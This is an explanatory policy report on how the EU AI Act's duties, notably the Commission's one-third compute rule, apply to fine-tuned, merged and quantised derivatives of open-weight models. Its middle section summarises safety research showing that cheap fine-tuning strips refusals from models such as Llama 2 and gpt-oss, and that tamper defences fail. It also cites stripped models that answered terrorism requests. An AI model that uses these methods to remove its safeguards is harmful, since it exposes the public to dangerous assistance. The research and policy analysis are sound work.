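# How release rules for open-weight AI models apply to fine-tuned versions, merges and small releasers

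## What a derivative model is, and what a release rule asks of its maker

A derivative model is an AI model made by altering or combining the published weights of existing models. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. Anyone who has the file can run the model on private hardware and change it. Once the weights have been downloaded, nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

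Laws that put safety duties on AI developers are mostly written for the first release, in which a company trains a large model, tests it, documents it and publishes it. With open weights, other people then download the model, change it and upload the result under their own names. Some of them work for large companies, but many work alone. Legislators have taken quite different approaches to these people's duties to the public and to the first company's remaining responsibility for their versions.

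### Ways of altering published weights

The base model is the model that somebody starts from, which can be a raw model or a chat model that its developer has already fine-tuned. The original developer is the company that trained and first released the base model, and a downstream modifier is an outsider who alters it.

Full fine-tuning trains a model further on additional data and may change all of its weights. For example, a modifier might train a general chat model on medical notes or on one law firm's documents.

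An adapter is a small add-on that the modifier trains while leaving the base model's weights frozen, which costs less than retraining the whole model. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on to a large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. The modifier can fold the add-on into the base weights and publish a complete model, or publish the add-on alone and leave users to download the base model separately. A rule that begins to apply when somebody publishes "a model" therefore has to specify whether the add-on alone counts.

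Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them, with little or no training. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, which shrinks the file and lets the model run on cheaper machines. A model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, and a 4-bit copy of one such model takes up 4.4, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Whoever makes the copy adds no data and normally wants it to behave like the original.

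Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. As Ritch (2026) notes in *Spanner*, it requires no access to the teacher's weights, so people can distil closed models too. A student trained from scratch contains none of the teacher's weights, so strictly speaking it is not a derivative, although it may have acquired many of the teacher's capabilities. Bin Adil and Aamir's software traces a model's ancestry by comparing weights, and they exclude distillation from its scope because this method cannot detect it. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's analysis of European law, nevertheless puts distillation at the top of its scale of customisation, above fine-tuning.

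People often apply several of these methods in turn. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba published a model called Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tuned chat version of it, and an independent uploader known as bartowski then published quantised copies of the chat version.

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to what kind of change someone has made. Ritch built a measure of the distance between two models' weights, with a maximum of 1.57, and independently trained models score close to that maximum. A fine-tuning run of 100 steps moved a model by 0.0176, while quantising to 4 bits moved one by 0.258, about fifteen times as far. An official who compared weights to find serious alterations would therefore examine the quantised model first, even though only the fine-tuning introduced new data.

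### How many there are

Most derivatives that the public can download are on Hugging Face, an American company's site for storing and sharing models. The site listed 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, and *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) found a usable record of the parent model for 750,495 of them. The cleaned data contained 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges. Adapters and quantisation, the two lightest procedures, account for about 60% of these.

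The true total is higher, though nobody knows by how much. Uploaders may leave the parent model field blank, and the site does not verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent, but some of those will be original models or abandoned tests. Counts differ even for a single family. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reported in August 2026 that Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, whereas Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site. Modifiers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research.

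Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 descendants of one IBM model, spread over five generations. Much of this work comes from individuals and small groups, and most of the models they produce have few users. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to the company's spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). A duty on every modifier would therefore fall mainly on people with small budgets and small audiences.

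### What a release mandate requires

A release mandate is a legal duty that applies when someone publishes a model. Unlike a licence, it does not require the releaser to get permission first. Mandates tend to draw on four requirements: testing the model for dangerous abilities, documenting it, notifying an authority, and reporting serious incidents after release.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains all four and places them on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, and must inform the firms that build the model into products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*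 (2025) explain the exceptions. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from both of these duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content.

The Act sets stricter rules for systemic-risk models, and its open-source exceptions do not cover them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must also track and report serious incidents, which the Commission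 says include theft of the weights.

Suppose the original developer has done everything the law requires, and a stranger then fine-tunes the model and republishes it. The developer's compliance work will still apply to the new version for some of the four duties more than for others.

Test results go out of date fastest, because they describe one particular set of weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A modifier may be able to override that training, and the original report on the model's refusals would then be wrong about the new version. Other modifiers raise the risk unintentionally, by improving a legitimate skill that also has harmful uses. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the original developer should test the base model in general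 conditions against standard benchmarks, and the modifier should test the altered model in the setting where people will use it. They add that if the unmodified base model is kept available, an investigator can give it the same input that led the altered model to produce something harmful, and see whether the fault was already there.

Documentation lasts better, because fine-tuning does not change the architecture or the original training data. The only thing missing is a record of the change, which uploaders often do not supply. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated standard inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models that people actually use, each with more than 100 downloads. All the inventories contained the basic fields that identify a model, but across the set the fields for limitations, responsible use and a meaningful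 description were sparse or missing.

A notification to the authority covers only the base model, not what others make from it. Incident reporting can also fail, because it depends on somebody hearing of the incident. If a fine-tuned copy helps a user commit a crime, the original developer may never learn of it, and the modifier may be an anonymous account that didn't name the parent model.

### Three answers

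The duty can apply to whoever republishes an altered model, who then has the same obligations for it as the original developer had for the base model. It can stay with the original developer, who is then responsible for what others foreseeably do to the model as well as for the model as released. Or it can lapse, so that nobody owes it for the altered version and any problems have to be covered by general law, such as liability for harm.

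The choice between the first two depends largely on knowledge and control, and neither party has enough of both. Original developers usually have money and staff, and they know how they trained the model. But they are unlikely to foresee every modification, as Williams and colleagues observe, and once the weights are public they have little oversight of what people do with them. A modifier knows what it has changed but may know little about how the base model was made. Still, a modifier who holds the weights can find and fix problems more easily than one who can only fine-tune through a company's online service.

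The first and third answers both give absurd results if applied without a threshold. If duties follow the weights in every case, a hobbyist who rounds a model's numbers to fit it on a laptop and then shares the file must run the full set of tests that a large company had to run. If duties lapse at the first alteration, a trivial change frees a dangerous model from all of them. Legislators can also give different answers for different duties. For instance, where the AI Act requires documentation from a modifier, the European Commission limits it to information on the modification. In most cases, though, a law needs to specify how large an alteration must be before it matters, and legislators have most often used training compute as the measure.

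### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4. This rule of thumb leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only part of their weights on each token, only the active part counts.

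For one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This matches the official figure reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Training an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, for example, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about seven times the 10^23 that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, and about a fourteenth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

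A modifier downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 long books. This takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10^8), or about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. The number of parameters is unchanged, so the compute depends only on the number of tokens, and the fine-tuning uses one part in 150,000 of the original compute. Williams and colleagues say fine-tuning usually takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, and this case is far below that.

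In another of the Commission's examples, also in PPC Land, 370,000 hours on one type of Nvidia chip correspond to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the original training would take a single chip about 47 years, and the fine-tuning less than three hours.

Training an adapter takes even less compute, about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because the modifier does not calculate changes to the frozen weights. A plain merge or a simple quantised copy uses no training tokens, so the formula gives zero.

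## Fine-tuning experiments: how much compute it takes to change a model's risk

A threshold set in training compute rests on the assumption that a modifier who adds little compute changes the model's risk very little. Researchers have been testing that assumption since 2023, mostly while studying how well safety training holds up under fine-tuning. They have found that weakening a model's refusals takes very little compute. Making a model more capable takes more, and how much more depends on what the base model already knows.

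### Weakening refusals

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight chat model, Meta's Llama 2, and a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. Ten examples designed to compromise the safety training were enough to do so, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, according to the policy paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on innocuous, general-purpose data, and on average the resulting models gave more harmful responses than the originals, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). In a later experiment, training on grade-school maths problems did the same kind of damage. Someone modifying a model can therefore weaken its safeguards without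 meaning to, and has no particular reason to check.

Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *BadLlama* (2023). Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version for under $200 of compute, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that $200 buys 100 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP at the rate in the European Commission's worked example. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so training the 70-billion-parameter model took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The modification used roughly 0.02 per cent of the original training compute.

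Models newer than Llama 2 have not held up any better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, trying 40 settings for each kind. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by how far the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

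A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition the harmfulness score can mislead, because a broken model may agree to every request without giving useful help. When Hossain and colleagues lifted the condition, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent on the general test. With it in place, all 21 models could still be pushed to a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

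The team also ran a smaller check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples. They don't report the compute, but an upper limit is easy to estimate. If each example was 1,000 tokens long and training went through the set 100 times, both generous guesses, the run used 6.4 million tokens. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion, so this is less than one part in two million. Even the whole search, with 30 trial runs, would come to about one part in 80,000.

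Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so far with little success. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of these defences stop the attacker after a fixed amount of training, but a real attacker who has the weights can keep training. The researchers ran the same attack for three passes through its data against six defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The defences often delayed the damage, but the delay offers little protection because the extra training costs a few dollars.

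### What ordinary fine-tunes do

All of these researchers were trying to do damage, but most modifiers are not. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers often tailor a model to one use, such as healthcare, and many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. One 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 is probably higher than an ordinary modifier would see, because the researchers picked the most harmful of 40 settings.

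The models people have actually uploaded are a better guide. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public derivatives of two small chat models, taken from Hugging Face, on 15 benchmarks. For derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the average score for handling harmful requests safely was 4.9 points below that of Meta's own chat version.

That average includes Meta's raw model, which is not a derivative of the chat version. Recalculating from the published figures without it gives an average loss of 3.1 points across seven derivatives. One model accounts for about two thirds of that loss, and another was 6.2 points safer than the original. The four models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety, and their main fault was refusing too many harmless requests.

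In the audit, all seven Llama derivatives did worse than the chat model on general knowledge and reasoning, by 9 points on average. Fine-tuning a small model for one job usually seems to make it worse at others, whereas a regulator concerned about growing capability would worry about it getting better.

Han and Takahashi's sample is small and not random. They preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Oddly, a version deliberately modified to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety. Perhaps a model this small refuses so little to begin with that removing its refusals barely changes the score. If so, the audit is weak evidence about derivatives of large models.

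### Raising capability: the gpt-oss test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of it that a capable outsider could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and perhaps seven figures in dollars for chip time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools.

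They first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0 per cent while keeping its scores on general tests. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, on hacking contests like those that students and professionals enter.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. For some tests, the researchers also had human experts' scores.

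The biology version improved a good deal, mostly because it no longer refused questions and had a browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered version scored higher than the experts. The altered version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three, and it roughly matched o3 on four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

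The training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the released model never refusing these tasks, which left no refusals to remove, and to its extensive earlier training in working through long tasks with tools. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

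According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The comparison exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same treatment and so compared the worst case of their own model with the ordinary case of its rivals. But a more patient attacker could have got further than the researchers did. Their training dataset was fairly small, their software was simple, and they did not try further pretraining, which they say might have restored some of the hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

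The paper does not report how much compute the runs used, so the exact share cannot be calculated. At $2 per chip-hour, the assumed budget of $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, or about 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's rate. That is more than the full training compute of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With an attacker on that budget in mind, OpenAI got a moderate gain in biology and almost none in hacking, whereas $200 had been enough to remove Llama 2's refusals.

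### When the base model lacks the knowledge

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model can provide dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lacked such information. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, they first filtered out text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and even the most compute-intensive filtering process added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

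The test of filtering used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the strictly filtered one got 35 per cent, where random guessing would get 25 per cent. Filtering did not reduce the model's general abilities.

Next they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered topics, over 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant to relearning it at the end. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within several hundred steps. Some of those safeguards quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

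The attack used 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Its share of chip time was higher, at about 0.2 per cent (34 hours against 15,632), probably because the fine-tuning used its chips less efficiently. A modifier who used a third of the original compute, the share at which the European rule generally starts to apply, could train on about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attackers did. Nobody has shown that filtering would withstand fine-tuning on that scale.

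O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They think data may be harder to obtain than compute. The collection from which they took their papers and test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, although that sum also covered other subjects. The 34 chip-hours would cost about $70 at the price assumed above. If they are right, a rule that counts compute leaves out the attack's larger expense, which is data.

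Filtering would leave gaps even if a filtered model fully resisted fine-tuning. When the researchers put the relevant text in a filtered model's prompt, as a search tool might, the model could use the information. An additional safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can produce without specific knowledge.

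Partial filtering may do very little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model's biology scores were no lower than expected from its general ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that, in models trained on biological sequences instead of text, fine-tuning may recover what filtering was meant to keep out. Still, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the curation of training data as a state-of-the-art method for keeping altered models benign, and no defence applied after pretraining has a comparable result.

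### Why compute is a weak guide

A derivative's danger depends much more on its base model than on the compute that the modifier adds. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with their safeguards intact and with them removed, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions widened as model size increased.

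Fine-tuning's share of a model's training compute doesn't reflect how much capability the fine-tuning unlocks, because the share depends only on the number of tokens. Fine-tuning on sixty-four examples uses the same tiny share for a small model as for a large one if both were trained on the same amount of text, but removing the large model's safeguards unlocks far more capability.

For the same reason, the reassuring result for gpt-oss applies only to 2025. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable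 American systems, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The test differs from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but someone modifying Kimi K3 would have much less capability to add than someone modifying gpt-oss.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove safeguards, need negligible compute and fall below any threshold for significant modification. The experiments support this for a capable base model with ordinary safety training. Some people edit the weights directly without any training, in which case the formula gives zero. The conclusion is less certain for a model that never learned the hazardous material, because an attacker may need a lot of data and perhaps a lot of compute. A threshold could also catch someone who makes a model more capable in general by pretraining it much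 further. A regulator could reasonably want to know about that, but most of these researchers are worried about a different risk.

### Evidence of actual harm

None of these experiments shows that a derivative has hurt anybody. They count refusals and correct answers, often to questions chosen because they are harmless, and such scores are only weak evidence that a model would lead to an attack.

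Third parties have removed the safety training from some models and posted them on mainstream download sites. Hadley's organisation included two of these when it tested 27 models with requests for help with terrorism. The two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests, while 57 per cent of responses across all 27 models were full refusals. Two models is a small sample, and models can also perform worse once their safety training is removed, so a model that complies may not give useful answers.

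The same organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which someone got practical help from an AI tool. The count covers all kinds of AI tools, and Hadley does not say that any of the cases involved a derivative. Such cases would be hard to find because a person who runs a stripped model on a private machine leaves no account or logs with a provider. Investigators would have to recover the machine to learn which model it was.

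## The European Union's one-third compute rule

European law measures a modification mainly by the compute used to make it, even though the experiments suggest that compute is a weak guide to danger. The rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, which fill a gap in the AI Act. In recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, the legislators accepted that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose AI models "into new models". They did not specify when a modification goes that far, or when the modifier becomes the new model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

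### The test

The Commission started from ordinary product law. Under the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new after important changes that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. By analogy, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

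The Commission added an "indicative criterion" for judging whether a modification is significant, which is met if the modification's training compute exceeds a third of the original model's. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which a modifier would reach by training the model on 5 trillion more tokens. That is 50,000 times the 100 million tokens used for the small fine-tune in the same example. At the chip speed and the $2 an hour assumed for the fine-tuning attacks, reaching the threshold would take about 137,000 chip-hours and cost about $270,000.

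The criterion does not settle every case, because the guidelines do not bind providers, the Commission promises to assess each case individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is more definite in its *General FAQ*, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when a modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

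Under the general test in the guidelines, someone who spends $200 removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model may have changed its systemic risk significantly and so become its provider. Under the FAQ, that person has no duties. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance professionals who advise or run businesses that use AI, treats the general test as the overarching rule but leaves open whether a low-compute modification changes anyone's duties in practice.

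A business that modifies a model can take a cautious or a pragmatic approach. The cautious approach is to document every adaptation, even when the law doesn't require it. The pragmatic approach is to assume the business has no duties unless the modification clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold, and to accept that it may have to defend that judgement. For most modifiers the pragmatic approach looks safe at present, because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation and that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

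### Why a third of the original

The Commission gives a separate reason for each group of duties. A model modified this heavily will have different properties, which authorities and firms building on it may need to know about, so the modifier should document them. The modifier will also have used a lot of data, so it should have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the base model was a systemic-risk model, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risk, so the modifier should assess it.

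The second reason is the strongest, because compute tracks the amount of data. The third reason is weaker. Using one-third of the original compute may well change a model's risk in unforeseen ways, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that far less can remove its safeguards. The Commission offers no experiment or calculation to support choosing one-third over a tenth or a half. It says only that it expects a significant change at that level, and it concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

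The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models equally whatever their number of parameters. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner. A share of the original compute avoids this because it depends only on the number of tokens.

Someone who retrains all the weights therefore crosses the threshold if the new training uses more than a third as many tokens as the original. Training an adapter takes a third less compute per token, so its maker can use up to half as many tokens as the original, or 7.5 trillion in the running example, before reaching the threshold.

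Under the one-third rule, the amount of additional training data that makes a firm a provider depends on how much data the base model was trained on, not on the model's size. Two of the Commission's worked examples are a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. A firm that trains the first on another 5 trillion tokens becomes a provider, because the threshold is 4 trillion. If it trains the second on the same data, it stays well below the threshold of 12 trillion. Developers often make a new model more capable by training it on more data, which also raises the threshold for everyone who modifies it, so in that respect the rule becomes more lenient as base models become more capable.

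### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier can apply the rule only if it knows how much compute the original developer used. An open-weight model's file shows the number of parameters, and anyone who also knows the number of training tokens can use the formula to estimate training compute. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. Because the rule compares two estimates, the errors can compound. If a modifier understates its own compute by 30 per cent and overstates the base model's by 30 per cent, a true share of 60 per cent appears as about 32 per cent, just below the one-third threshold.

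Some developers publish neither their compute nor their token count. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk base model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

In the running example, the fallback threshold is less than 5 per cent of the original compute. A modifier who didn't know the base model's training compute would reach it after about 690 billion tokens, instead of 5 trillion under the usual threshold. The fallback is almost always lower because it is a third of the minimum compute for the base model's class, and most models in the class used more than the minimum. For a base model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is only a hundredth of the usual threshold.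 It can be higher only for exceptional models, such as one that the Commission has placed in the systemic-risk class although its training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

Even the lower fallback threshold, about 19,000 chip-hours or $38,000 at the assumed price, is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A small company could still spend that much, and might become a provider merely because the original developer kept its token count private, which has no consequences for that developer under this rule.

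### What a new provider owes

If the base model was not in the systemic-risk class, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. This follows from recital 109, which suggests that the modifier could add information about its changes, including new sources of training data, to the existing technical documentation. The copyright policy and the summary of training content likewise cover only the added data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Some of these duties may not apply if the modifier publishes the result under a free and open-source licence.

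A modifier who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model has the same high-impact capabilities as the original, so the modifier must meet all the obligations of the original developer of such a model, including protecting it against theft and cyberattack. When notifying the Commission, the modifier must estimate the compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

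The modifier may argue in its notification that the altered model does not match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk, but it must produce the evidence. It must comply while the Commission considers the argument, and it cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to safeguards it has built in. These duties would overwhelm an individual, but an individual is unlikely to reach the compute threshold, since a third of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $3.8 million at the assumed price. However, if the Commission relied on the general test against someone who had used little compute, the same duties would apply in full.

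A company can also become a model's provider without altering the model. If a developer clearly bars others from distributing or using its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission regards that firm as the model's provider, regardless of how much compute it has added.

### The original developer's later versions

The one-third rule applies only to changes made by someone other than the model's original developer or a party acting for it. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main run in which the developer builds the model's general abilities. Any later changes by the developer or a party acting for it are part of the same lifecycle and do not legally create a new model, however much compute they use.

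Moonshot AI's Kimi models illustrate the asymmetry between original developers and outsiders. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), and then made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more, according to Moonshot's site, Kimi. The second round used about 97 per cent as much compute as the first. An outsider who had done the same work would have used almost three times the one-third threshold. Because Moonshot did it, K2.5 probably counts as a later stage of K2, unless the Commission decides that 15 trillion tokens amount to a new large pre-training run.

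The original developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continuously assess the risks. It must also track the model's total compute and notify the Commission if it will pass 10^25 FLOP. The original developer's advantage is mainly extra time. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance models they released before 2 August 2025, and this grace period covers the model's entire lifecycle. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025, so on a literal reading it has until 2027 to comply for K2.5 as well. A company that heavily modified K2.5 in 2026 had no grace period. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear how such modifiers are supposed to meet their obligations when the original developer may not yet have met its own.

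A draft of the guidelines treated original developers and other modifiers more evenly. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). Under this draft, a developer's own modification could also produce a distinct model if it used enough compute. The thresholds were fixed at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models, each a third of the compute at which a model entered the class. At that stage, the AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure.

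The final rule is much more generous to modifiers. The figures below, calculated with the formula, are the number of tokens someone could use to retrain a model before reaching the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models.

| Base model, trained on 15 trillion tokens | April 2025 draft | Final rule, original compute unknown | Final rule, original compute known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 69 billion | 690 billion | 5 trillion |
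| 70 billion parameters | 7.9 billion | 79 billion | 5 trillion |

The draft also contained a safeguard that the Commission later dropped. If the base model's compute was below 10^25 FLOP and the modification raised the total above that threshold, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model, provided it knew or should have known the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the base model's systemic risks, because it had not been in the systemic-risk class.

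Without that safeguard, some models can enter the class unnoticed. For example, a modifier could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model of 9 × 10^24. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier would have added only 22 per cent of the base model's compute, too little to meet the one-third criterion. The same can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still rely on the general test or designate the model as a systemic risk, but only if it knew the model existed.

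The AI Office also wrote in the draft that it assumed no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk at the time. The Commission left that sentence out of the July text.

### Who answers for smaller modifications

Nearly all derivatives use far less compute than the one-third threshold, and the Commission does not specify who is responsible for them. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original developer remains responsible. It suggests a possible exception, based on the Blue Guide, if the modifier puts the altered model on the market under its own name. That exception would cover almost every modified model on Hugging Face, because each upload appears under the uploader's account. It would therefore turn hobbyists into providers, which the Commission has tried hard to avoid.

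The guidelines better support the reading that a fine-tune by an unrelated developer falls outside the original model's lifecycle. The Commission defines the lifecycle to include work by the provider or on its behalf, and adds that different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model. On this reading, if the fine-tune is also below the one-third compute threshold, nobody owes documentation or test results for that version.

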